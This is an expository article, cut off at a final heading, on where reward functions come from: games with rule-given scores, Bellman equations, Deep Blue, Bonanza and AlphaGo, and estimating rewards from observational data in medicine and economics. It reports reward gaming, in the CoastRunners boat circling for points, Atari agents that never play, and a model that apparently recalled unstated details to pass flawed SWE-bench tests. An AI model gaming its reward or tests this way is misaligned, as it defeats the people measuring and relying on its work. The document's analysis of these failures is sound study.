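# Estimating reward functions from observational data, and why games do not require it

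## What a reward function is and why a game supplies one

A reward function assigns a number to an action taken in a particular situation, measuring how good the action is at that moment by some standard. Economists call this a utility or payoff function. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, needs a reward function before it can start, because the program adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward.

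The rules of chess supply the reward function. A hospital, a road authority or a shop has no such rules, so anyone who wants to train or judge a way of making decisions there has to estimate the reward from evidence. This is often observational data, meaning records of decisions that the analyst did not assign, such as what doctors prescribed, which route drivers took or what customers bought.

### The terms and the Bellman equation

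Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, and both fields start from the same few objects. The state s is the situation, and the action a is what somebody does in it. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that s′ comes next. The reward r(s,a) is the number described above. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that arrives one period later. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (In economics the word usually means a tax or a regulation, which causes some confusion between the two fields.)

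A reward covers one step. The value of a state, written V(s), is the expected sum of all rewards from that state onward, with the next period's reward multiplied by β, the one after by β², and so on. Under the best possible policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. In words, a state is worth the reward from the best action now, plus the discounted average worth of wherever that action leads. The expression in braces, for one given action, is Q(s,a): the value of taking that action first and acting as well as possible afterwards.

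Suppose a water pump is new, worn or broken, and each month its owner runs it or replaces it. Let β be ½, which is far too low for monthly decisions but keeps the arithmetic short.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Run | 10 | Worn |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn or broken, ½ each |
| Worn | Replace | −5 | New |
| Broken | Replace | −10 | New |

One way to solve the equation is to guess that every state is worth 0, put that guess into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. The first pass gives 10, 4 and −10 for new, worn and broken. The second gives 12, 2.5 and −5, the third gives 11.25, 3.375 and −4, and the numbers settle at 12, 4 and −4. Rawat and Rust explain that the procedure always converges to a single answer because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most β, but that convergence is very slow when β is close to 1.

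At the solution, running the worn pump is worth 4 + ½(½ × 4 + ½ × −4) = 4, and replacing it is worth −5 + ½ × 12 = 1, so the owner should run it until it breaks. Replacing the broken pump gives a reward of −10, but the broken state has a value of −4 because the owner then has a new pump.

### Payoffs on a board and scores on a screen

The rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go specify almost every part of this scheme. In *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, Igami (2017) models all three as the same kind of game. Two players alternate moves, both see the whole board, the rules determine which moves are legal, and each move leads to exactly one next position. Every position is one of four types: the game continues, the first player has won, the first player has lost, or the game is a draw. The first player's payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and the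 second player's is the negative of that.

That is the whole reward function. These games are hard because they have so many possible positions, which Igami puts at roughly 10^47 for chess, 10^71 for shogi and 10^171 for Go. In principle one could start from the finished games and work backwards to the exact value of every position, but no computer could do it in a lifetime. Knowing more about what the players want would not reduce the computation.

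A video game gives rewards more often. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a widely used test-bed built around an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console of 1977. At each step the learning program receives the picture on the screen, chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and receives a reward, typically the change in the score since the last frame. To connect a game to the learning program, a programmer must find where the game keeps its score in the console's memory and what marks the end of play, according to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014). But the game's makers have already defined the score, so the programmer only has to find it.

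A program that learns such a game therefore has four advantages whose absence matters a great deal later. The rules fix the reward, so two people computing it will agree. The reward is complete, because a clumsy win at chess counts as much as a beautiful one and nothing outside the board affects the result. The program can compute the reward for any action in any state, including moves that no human player has ever made. It can also replay the game without limit.

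The Atari emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console, and it can save a position and return to it later. Bellemare and colleagues measured the benefit of returning to saved positions by comparing programs that learned by playing forward with search programs that tried out several continuations from the saved position before each move. Search did better than both the learners and some simple fixed strategies in 49 of 55 games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best learner scored 665 and the best search program 5,132. Learning programs have improved enormously since 2012, so the size of the gap is out of date. But both kinds of program had the same reward, so the comparison shows how much a decision maker gains from being able to take a move back. Doctors don't have this option, because they can't return a patient to an earlier state and try a different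 drug.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have often controlled the process that generates their data, so they were limited by computing power. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls this privilege "simulator omnipotence". Economists have mostly had to work with existing data.

### Reward and value in three game programs

The only rewards in chess are 1, −1 and 0. The points that chess books assign to pieces are rough estimates of value, which people made from experience: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. They reflect how much each piece tends to help a player win. A player who loses with a queen still on the board does not receive 9 points for it.

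Igami's account of three famous programs is useful because each contains a very large set of such numbers, obtained in a different way.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored a position as a weighted sum of its features (material, pawn structure, king safety). The published version had 8,150 weights. With advice from grandmasters, the engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the program played well enough, rather than fitting them to data. The program then looked a fixed number of moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and assumed that its opponent scored them the same way.

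Kunihito Hoki's shogi program Bonanza has 50 million weights, too many to set by hand, so Hoki fitted them to 50,000 recorded games between professionals. These games contain about 5 million positions, each paired with the move played. He looked for weights that would make the program, searching ahead, choose the professionals' moves. His method relies on a softmax model of choice, in which a player is more likely to pick a move the higher its value.

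Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind first trained a neural network on 160,000 online games to predict the moves of strong players, and it predicted 55.7% of moves correctly in games it had not seen. DeepMind then improved this network by having it play against versions of itself. Finally, DeepMind trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from a position, using 30 million positions from simulated games and the recorded winners of those games.

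Igami interprets all three sets of numbers as approximations to the probability of winning, or to some quantity that rises and falls with it. This amounts to a value because, under the Bellman equation with payoffs of 1 and −1 and no discounting, the value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If draws are impossible, that is 2P − 1, where P is the probability of winning. Igami points out that a program with the exact value of every position would not need to search ahead.

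None of the three estimates the reward for winning. Hoki's 50 million weights and DeepMind's 30 million positions were used to predict who would win, and the rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss were set before any games were collected.

This matters for Igami's comparison of Bonanza to John Rust's well-known 1987 econometric model of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust used Zurcher's record of engine replacements to estimate Zurcher's utility function. The two estimation routines are almost the same, but the unknowns differ. Hoki knew from the rules of the game what his professionals wanted, whereas Rust had no such rules for Zurcher and had to infer what he wanted from his decisions.

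AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, used no human games and began from random play. A program can learn how to win at Go without human examples because the rules determine when it has won. Igami warns that AlphaGo Zero's greater strength does not prove that human data do harm, since it also had a larger network.

### When the rule rewards the wrong thing

A game always has a scoring rule, but that rule may not measure what the person training the program cares about, so the contrast between games and the rest of the world is less clear than it may seem.

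The standard example is the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a program they trained on the game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

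The score here was a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The reward was still fixed, complete and computable, the game could be replayed as often as needed, and the program maximised the score correctly. But the assumption that a higher score meant better racing was wrong. Hard optimisation exposed this error, which casual play would have hidden.

Milder versions occur in the Atari games. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis and Double Dunk the best of their simple strategies was to do nothing, which meant never playing and so never losing a point. Researchers also edit the score before training. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), nearly all programs rescale it, and some keep only its sign, so that gains of 10 and 1,000 points both count as 1. This makes learning steadier across many games, but the program then maximises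 something other than the score on the screen.

Newer work with rule-given rewards has the same trouble, and the rule there is often an automatic check. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a set of software tests passes or fails. Either result can serve as a reward, and a computer can produce it millions of times without human judgment. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through "continual interaction with a formal proving system". David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose essay that article reports, described the older game settings in words that fit these checkers equally well, as "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" (quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025)).

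A precisely defined reward can still be incorrect. One example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, writes a repair, and succeeds if the repair passes every hidden test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

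In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details specific to one repair. One of them imports a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description doesn't ask for. One problem, for example, describes a single fault, but its tests cover three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 attempts, so bad tests would be more common among them. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and did not examine the other 362. These faults matter most when comparing the strongest models. Once models solve nearly everything else, the remaining differences between them come largely from problems like these.

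OpenAI was auditing the tests as a way to measure performance. If a program were trained against them, the test results would be its reward, and it would learn to guess function names. In a possible sign of this, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled an unstated parameter from the software's release notes.

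OpenAI first advised developers to move to a successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Some tests erred in the other direction and were so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. Human reviewers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for an automated review. The faults arose partly because programmers had written the tests to confirm one specific change to their own project, and the benchmark's builders then used them as a general definition of success.

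### Worlds that come without a reward

Some tasks inside games have no score. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes four such tasks in Minecraft, a building game in which players choose their own aims. Programs had to find a cave, build an animal pen in a village, build a house in the style of its neighbours, and "create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it". It is hard to see how code could measure how scenic a picture is. The organisers supplied no reward function. Instead, people watched pairs of videos and said which program had done the task better, and a rating system turned their answers into scores.

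*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second round, held in 2022 with 63 teams. The best team averaged 0.73 on the rating scale, compared with 2.17 and 2.43 for two expert human players and −1.35 for a program acting at random. None of the top three teams had learned a reward function. The winners combined hand-written scripts with image detectors, and the next two imitated recorded human play. Two teams tried to learn a reward from people's comparisons and scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the organisers' own imitation program at −0.32. These scores reflect the models of 2022 and a training limit of four days on one graphics card, so they are weak evidence against learned rewards in general. They do suggest that the lack of a reward function was a handicap, and that learning one was harder than working without one.

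The same competition had an introductory task, obtaining a diamond shovel, for which the organisers provided a reward function. They provided none for the other four tasks, although all five ran in Minecraft with the same physics and controls. The reward function therefore came from the organisers rather than from the Minecraft world.

Simulators of traffic or patients are in the same position. Rawat describes a model in reinforcement learning as a transition probability together with a reward function, and a simulator provides the transition probability. A good traffic simulator can predict the journey times and collisions that would follow from a new set of signals, but it can't be used to determine how many minutes of delay are worth one collision. Somebody must choose that number, and the choice can determine the policy.

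Suppose the charge of 10 for a pump breakdown covers only the emergency call-out. If the pump serves a hospital ward, its owner may want to count the patients' missed treatment as well, and raise the charge to 25. The pump wears out exactly as before, but the values of the new, worn and broken states become 10, 0 and −20. Running the worn pump is now worth −1, against 0 for replacing it, so the best policy is to replace it early. A perfect simulation of the pump would be equally consistent with both charges.

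## Deciding which unknown reward has to be estimated

The owner of the hospital pump lacks only one number, which is how much the reward should fall when patients miss treatment. Most people who want a reward function outside a game lack several things, and each requires different evidence.

### Four gaps in the evidence

Medical records give results only for the treatments that patients received. If a patient took a drug, nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient without it. In chess, the rules determine the result of any finished game, even one that nobody has played.

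Adding more records doesn't fill this gap, because the people who made the decisions had reasons for them. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) gives the example of hotel prices. Hotels charge more as they fill up, so high prices and full hotels go together in the data. A chain can therefore use a competitor's posted prices to estimate how full the competitor's hotels are. But a manager who used the same data to decide whether to raise every price by 5% would wrongly conclude that higher prices attract more guests.

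Analysts use a proxy when an outcome arrives late or isn't measured. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that death is an important but sparse signal, while rewarding shorter hospital stays can encourage sending patients home too early. For phone apps that encourage healthy habits, the proxy is often a short-term response, which may not lead to lasting health.

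Even complete records of every outcome would not determine how much each outcome counts. If a clinic sends patients to whichever doctor is free, it can see more of them in a day, but fewer of them see a doctor who knows them. Somebody has to give each effect a weight to combine the two into one reward, and Zhao points out that such weights contain judgments about severity, timing and trade-offs.

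Finally, a person's reward is private. A commuter who drives instead of taking the train weighs time against money and comfort, but an observer sees only the choice to drive. Two commuters with the same journey may choose differently for reasons the observer can't see. People may be unable to write their reward down even when they want to. Rawat and Rust cite the problem of training a robot to scramble an egg, for which reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what the reward should be.

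These gaps need different remedies. Analysts can run experiments to learn the outcomes of actions that people rarely chose, and they can wait for outcomes that arrive late. They can treat choices as evidence about private rewards if they are willing to assume something about how people choose. Surveys can inform the weights, but somebody still has to decide whose answers count.

### Three targets, one prescription

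In medical or commercial records, "the reward" can mean the expected outcome of an action, the preferences of the person who acted, or the objective that a new system should serve. Analysts often confuse these three quantities, which can differ widely even in the case of one doctor and one drug.

Suppose a drug prevents strokes but sometimes causes serious bleeding. Giving it to 1,000 patients of a certain kind would prevent 30 strokes and cause 20 serious bleeds. (These figures are invented.) Those two numbers are the expected outcome of prescribing it.

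The patients' doctor almost never does. She feels more responsible for a bleed caused by her prescription than for a stroke that would have happened anyway, so she counts a bleed as 2 and a stroke as 1. By her weights, treating all 1,000 patients gains 30 and loses 40, a total of −10. The patients fear disability more than bleeding, so they count a stroke as 2 and a bleed as 1. By their weights, the drug gains 60 and loses 20, a total of +40.

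A program that maximised the doctor's reward would withhold the drug, which would correctly reflect her preferences. But if the hospital wanted the program to serve the patients, the program estimated the wrong reward. More of her prescriptions would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate of her own reward more precise.

Her choices don't isolate her preferences either. She might share the patients' weights but believe, wrongly, that the drug prevents only 5 strokes per 1,000. It then gains 10 and loses 20, the total is again −10, and she again withholds it. Economists often deal with this by assuming that people know the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. (In professional tennis the server's reward is known, so researchers can do the reverse and estimate the server's beliefs.)

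The expected outcome is also easy to mistake for the patient's risk, a simpler quantity. A model may accurately predict who will have a stroke without showing whose stroke the drug would prevent. Athey finds this confusion common in business. As of 2017, for example, Facebook's tool for advertisers optimised for clicks, not for the advertisement's effect on what people did.

In chess all three targets are the same. A win is the outcome, the players want it, and the programmer wants the program to achieve it. That is why Hoki could safely fit Bonanza to professionals' moves. Outside games, the targets can also be nearly the same when a system acts for the person whose choices it learned from, as a route planner does when it learns from its user's trips.

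Two research fields estimate the preferences of the person who acted. Econometricians use dynamic discrete choice to estimate a decision maker's rewards from a sequence of choices, and machine-learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, the economists mainly want to predict what people would do under a different policy, while the computer scientists mainly want to train a program from expert demonstrations. The economists therefore need the person's actual preferences, admirable or not. The computer scientists use the expert's preferences as a substitute for the objective, which works only if the expert wanted the right thing.

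| Target | Question about the drug | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome of an action | How many strokes and bleeds would follow if these patients took it? | Treatments with their outcomes, or a randomised trial | Causal estimation, with a correction for confounding |
| Preferences of the person who acted | What was the doctor trading off? | Her choices and what she knew when she made them | Dynamic discrete choice or inverse reinforcement learning |
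| Objective of the new system | How bad is a stroke compared with a bleed, and who decides? | Patients' stated preferences, their own choices, and a decision by someone accountable | Surveys and explicit weights |

Most projects need more than one row. To choose a policy, the hospital needs both the weights and the number of each outcome (30 strokes and 20 bleeds).

### Prediction and judgment

The economics paper *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives a formal account of this division of labour. It starts from the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, in which a person chooses an action x without knowing the state θ and receives a payoff u(x,θ). The theory normally assumes that the person knows u, so they can only improve their decision by learning more about θ. The paper drops this assumption and examines how the person comes to know u.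 In the paper's terms, prediction gives the probabilities of the states, and judgment is the work of finding out what each action would be worth in each state, which takes time and effort.

The paper's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent, it would only need to know that it is better to approve honest payments and refuse fraudulent ones. When it is unsure, it needs to know how much worse each mistake is than the correct decision.

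Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $200, refusing an honest one costs $10 in lost business, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of fraud, the bank should refuse when 200p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p is above about 4.8%. If offended customers tend to close their accounts, so that a wrongful refusal costs $50, the threshold rises to 20%. A better fraud detector would estimate p more accurately, but it would not help the bank determine whether a wrongful refusal costs $10 or $50.

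The formal model has two states and two actions. A safe action gives a reward of S in both states. A risky action gives either R or r, with R > S > r, and the decision maker doesn't know which it gives in which state. Before she thinks about it, the chance that it gives R is v in each state, independently of the other state.

Let S = 6, R = 10 and r = 0, and let v and the probability of each state be ½. With neither prediction nor judgment, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so she takes the safe action, which is worth 6. A perfect prediction without judgment does not change her choice, because the risky action is still worth 5 on average in either state.

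Judgment helps even without prediction. If judgment takes no effort, she learns the risky payoff in both states and takes the risky action when it pays 10 in both, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise she takes 6, so she averages 7. With both prediction and judgment, she needs to consider only the risky payoff in the state she is in. She takes 10 half the time and 6 otherwise, so she averages 8.

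So a perfect forecast is worth 0 to someone who knows nothing about the payoffs and 1 to someone who knows them all. The value of 0 assumes that the person is equally ignorant about the payoffs in every state. A doctor with a rough idea of when a drug works would gain something from a better diagnosis.

Judgment in the model takes time. In each period of thought she works out the payoff with probability λ, and each period of delay multiplies what she finally receives by δ. Together these shrink her expected payoff by the factor

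λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

Once a prediction has identified the state, thinking is worth 8λ̂, so she should think only if λ̂ is at least 6/8. With δ at 0.9, this requires λ to be at least about 23%. Without a prediction, λ̂ must be at least about 0.89, because she may spend time thinking about a state that never occurs.

Over this range, better prediction makes working out the reward more worthwhile. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the relation reverses when judgment becomes very easy (λ̂ above roughly 0.94 in this example). Someone who can quickly work out the payoffs in every state has less need to know which state she is in.

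One argument is that a machine can take over a decision once someone has worked out and written down the best action in each state, and that this is relatively straightforward for self-driving cars. That is true of stopping at a red light, but it is much less straightforward to decide how much slower a car should go to make an accident slightly less likely.

They assume that only humans can do judgment, because AI had no way to estimate a person's utility function beyond some rudimentary experiments. This was too strong even then. In the same volume, Athey describes decades of work in which economists estimated utility functions from people's choices, and a smaller machine-learning literature with the same aim.

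The model also has a single decision maker, whose payoffs already exist and only need to be discovered. Even if the doctor thought until she knew exactly how much she dislikes causing a bleed, she would not have settled whether the hospital should use her weights or her patients'.

### Copying behaviour instead

Imitation learning copies recorded behaviour, so it doesn't need to estimate a reward. It estimates the policy directly, as how often people took each action in each state. Ordinary prediction methods can do this, and they don't require the people to have acted well or even consistently. Economists make the same distinction between reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, and structural models, which try to recover the preferences behind it.

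If a hospital wants software to draft the prescriptions its doctor would have written anyway, it can copy her decisions without estimating her reward function. But the software would also copy her mistakes, so it would withhold the stroke drug too.

It also depends on the environment staying the same. The pump owner, with her original charge of 10 for a breakdown, always runs a worn pump, since running it is worth 4 to her and replacing it is worth 1. Suppose the government now offers a grant for replacing worn pumps early. Any grant above 3 would make her replace hers. A program that had copied her would go on running worn pumps whatever the size of the grant, because she had never replaced one in the records. An analyst who knew her rewards could add the grant to them, solve the Bellman equation again and predict the change. (Getting the 4 and the 1 is the hard part, because a record of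 a woman who always runs her worn pump reveals only which number is larger.)

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people adapt their behaviour to the policies they live under, so a pattern estimated under one policy may disappear under another. Preferences are more likely to stay the same, and Rawat and Rust cite his argument, now known as the Lucas critique, as part of the case for estimating them.

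New options pose a similar problem because there is no behaviour to copy. Athey cites Daniel McFadden's transport work from the early 1970s as the classic example. By assuming that travellers choose whatever gives them the most utility, an analyst can estimate how they value the characteristics of existing options and then predict how many would use an extension of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system.

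Reduced-form prediction is still possible under the critique in some cases. If a tax has gone up and down many times, an analyst can include it in the model and see how people responded. But Rawat and Rust report that Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, with little variation over time, so the records can't directly show how Danes would behave if new cars were much cheaper.

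Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, estimated the preferences instead. They used nearly 39 million observations of Danes keeping, buying, selling or doing without a car under the existing taxes. Their model covers the whole car market, which matters because a lower tax on new cars would also change the price of used ones, and therefore the choices of people who never buy new. After estimating what different kinds of consumers want, they changed the tax rates in the model and computed the resulting market.

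The simulations in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* show that Denmark could collect more tax in total by lowering the tax on new cars, and do better still by also raising the fuel tax. With both changes, tax revenue, car ownership and aggregate welfare rise, while Danes drive less, own newer cars and emit less carbon dioxide. A program that only copied Danish car owners would have no basis for these predictions.

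Rawat and Rust compare this use of a model to "crash testing" a policy before it takes effect. Rust also co-wrote the Danish study, so the comparison comes from an advocate of the method, and the test is only as informative as the model. The model fits the existing data well, but that is limited reassurance, because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well and still imply different behaviour once the environment changes. Estimating a reward makes it possible to predict behaviour under a new tax, but doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right.

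Car owners' preferences are enough to predict what they would buy, but the study also found that aggregate welfare rises. To find this, the researchers had to add up different people's gains and losses, which requires a view about how much each person counts. According to Rawat and Rust, the reform would benefit most Danes. Whether that justifies it depends on what the others lose and how much those losses should matter, which can't be determined from car records.

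### Profit and survival as ready-made scores

Companies want profit and patients want to live. Profit or survival could serve as a score, much as winning does in chess, so the problem may seem easier than described above.

For some decisions, the reward is easy to observe. When a website owner chooses between two layouts for a checkout page, the money arrives within minutes, it comes in one unit, and the owner's objective is the one that counts. The owner can also show the layouts to customers at random and compare the revenue, which makes their position almost as good as that of a program playing Atari. Athey wrote in 2019 that firms like Google and Facebook each ran 10,000 or more randomised trials a year to test small improvements to their algorithms.

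The problem gets harder when effects are spread over time. A shop that raises its prices may earn more this month but lose customers over the next two years. Firms that experiment quickly need a measure that is available soon, and Athey describes finding one that also tracks their long-term goals as a substantive problem. Profit is also the reward of the firm's owners only. The bank's $10 covers its own lost business but not the harm to a customer stranded at a petrol station with a refused card, which a regulator might want to count.

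Even a firm that cares only about this month's profit may not know what its alternatives would have earned. The hotel chain knows its objective, but it can't tell from its records how much it would make if every room cost 5% more.

Survival works best as a score when death is common, comes soon and outweighs the other effects of treatment. It works badly for the stroke drug because many patients survive a stroke with a disability, which a survival score doesn't measure. It works better in intensive care, and Zhao describes sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a recurring benchmark for reinforcement learning in medicine. But doctors there treat the sickest patients differently, for reasons that the records only partly capture. A program that used the death rate among treated patients as the penalty for treatment could learn to withhold the strongest drugs from the people who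 most need them.

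## Estimating the reward from recorded outcomes

The program that learns to withhold strong drugs from the sickest patients makes a mistake that statisticians understand well and can sometimes correct. Its records list each patient's treatment and whether the patient lived. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the reward of a treatment is the chance that a patient of a given kind would survive if given it.

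### Potential outcomes

Let a = 1 mean giving a drug and a = 0 mean withholding it. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The drug's effect on the patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient. The lecture notes *Introduction to causal inference*, following Holland (1986), call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and treat it as a problem of missing data.

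Averages are easier to estimate. The reward is

r(s,a) = E[Y(a) | s]

which is the average outcome if everyone in state s received action a. The records give a different average, E[Y | s,a], which covers only the patients in state s who actually received a. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. Cars that brake hard are often about to crash, but a driver who wants to know whether braking hard would prevent a crash needs another kind of evidence.

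The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) covers three assumptions that together make the two averages equal. One is that the actions are well defined, so that the outcome of a patient recorded as receiving the drug is Y(1). This can fail because, as Zhao warns, a hospital record may show that a treatment was ordered rather than given. The data then describe the effect of ordering the drug.

There must also be no unmeasured confounder, which is a variable missing from the recorded state that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Patients who took the drug would then have had the same average outcome without it as patients with the same recorded state who did not take it. In symbols, Y(a) is independent of the action, given s.

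The last assumption is overlap. In every state, doctors must sometimes have chosen each of the actions being compared, or there are no outcomes to average for the missing action. An analyst can check this by counting the patients who received each action in each state, but can't tell from the same records whether a confounder is missing.

### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. (The figures are invented.)

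| Patients | Treatment | Number | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Severe | No drug | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild | Drug | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Mild | No drug | 400 | 360 | 90% |

Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 335 survived, or 67%. Of the 500 who didn't, 410 survived, or 82%. The drug looks harmful because doctors gave it mostly to severe patients, who were more likely to die whether or not they took it. Among severe patients, survival was 10 percentage points higher with the drug, and among mild patients it was 5 points higher. Severity is a confounder, but the hospital recorded it, so an analyst can correct for it in several ways.

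Regression on outcomes estimates m(s,a), the average outcome for each state and action, and then averages these predictions over all n patients as if everyone had received the same action:

(1/n) Σ m(sᵢ,a)

With only two states, m is the survival rate in each row of the table. If everyone took the drug, survival would be ½ × 60% + ½ × 95% = 77.5%. If nobody did, it would be ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%.

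Inverse-probability weighting starts from the logging policy, which is the rule, usually unknown, that the doctors were following when they made these decisions. Write e(a|s) for the probability that they chose action a in state s. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ 1{aᵢ = a} yᵢ / e(a|sᵢ)

where 1{aᵢ = a} equals 1 if patient i received action a and 0 otherwise. Doctors gave the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, so each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times and each treated mild patient 5 times. In effect, every mild patient who took the drug also represents four who didn't. This gives 240 × 1.25 + 95 × 5 = 775 survivors per 1,000 with the drug, or 77.5%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 50 × 5 + 360 × 1.25 = 700, or 70%.

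The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It takes the regression's predictions and adds a weighted average of their errors:

(1/n) Σ [ m(sᵢ,a) + 1{aᵢ = a} (yᵢ − m(sᵢ,a)) / e(a|sᵢ) ]

The method has this name because the estimate is right if either the outcome model m or the probabilities e are right. Suppose an analyst ignores severity in the regression and predicts 67% survival for everyone on the drug. The regression then predicts 28 survivors too many among the treated severe patients and 28 too few among the treated mild ones. After weighting, the correction is −28 × 1.25 + 28 × 5 = 105 survivors per 1,000 patients, which raises the estimate from 67% to 77.5%. If the analyst instead gets the regression right but assumes that every patient had a 50% chance of getting the drug, the prediction errors cancel within each severity group and the estimate is still 77.5%. If the analyst makes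 both mistakes, the estimate is 67%.

Once the analyst has the rewards, they can also evaluate policies that no doctor followed. Under the doctors' actual decisions, 74.5% of patients survived. Giving the drug to every severe patient and no mild ones would raise this to 75%, and giving it to everyone to 77.5%. (When treatment is a long series of decisions, the weights multiply from step to step, which makes such estimates much less stable.)

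### Thin data and wrong models

Regression gives wrong estimates when the model's functional form is wrong, and the error is hardest to notice where there are few data. Suppose no mild patient had taken the drug, and the analyst assumed that the drug raises everyone's survival rate by the same number of points. The model would add the 10-point gain estimated from severe patients to the 90% survival rate of untreated mild patients, and predict that every mild patient who took the drug would survive.

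Weighting can't produce an estimate in this case, because it would have to divide by zero. With very little overlap, its estimate is erratic. If only one of the 500 mild patients had taken the drug, that patient would have a weight of 500. The estimated survival from treating everyone would then be 80% if that patient lived and 30% if that patient died. Zhao notes that weighting is unbiased when the data cover the relevant actions well but can have extreme variance, while outcome models are more stable but sensitive to misspecification.

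Analysts can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. They can also restrict the question to kinds of patients whom doctors treated both ways, but then they learn nothing about the rest. These precautions matter most when a program searches for the best policy, because, as Zhao notes, it may recommend rare actions where the data offer the least support.

The doubly robust estimator protects against one bad model, but it still needs all three assumptions. Zhao advises researchers to report several estimators and to treat agreement among them only as a diagnostic, because they may all depend on the same false assumption.

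### Removing severity from the records

Now suppose the hospital never recorded severity. The analyst knows only that 335 of 500 treated patients and 410 of 500 untreated patients survived. All three estimators now give the same wrong survival rates, 67% with treatment and 82% without, because none can adjust for severity.

No better formula exists, because two different hospitals could have produced these records. One is the hospital above, where the drug raises survival from 70% to 77.5%. In the other, doctors decide who gets the drug by tossing a coin, and the drug really does lower survival from 82% to 67%. Any formula applied to these records gives the same answer for both hospitals, but the correct answer is a gain of 7.5 percentage points in the first and a loss of 15 in the second.

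Records of a million patients would show the same percentages and leave the same two possibilities. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Without data on severity or some further assumption, the drug's effect is not identified.

Machine learning is very good at choosing the shape of m when there are many recorded variables, but Athey argues that it helps little with identification. The usual test of a predictive model doesn't help either. A model that predicts 67% survival for treated patients and 82% for untreated ones will be accurate on new patients at both hospitals as long as the doctors keep prescribing as before. It fails once somebody uses it to change the prescriptions. Athey notes that researchers can check a prediction against new outcomes but typically have no unbiased measure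 of the true causal effect to compare with their estimate.

Hidden confounders cause this problem even if the new policy never uses them. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) considers a program that chooses actions using only the recorded context x. To choose well, the program still needs p(y | x, do(a)), the distribution of outcomes when it sets the action itself. The records instead provide p(y | x, a), the distribution of outcomes when the hidden variable influenced the action.

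### Outcomes that depend on the decision

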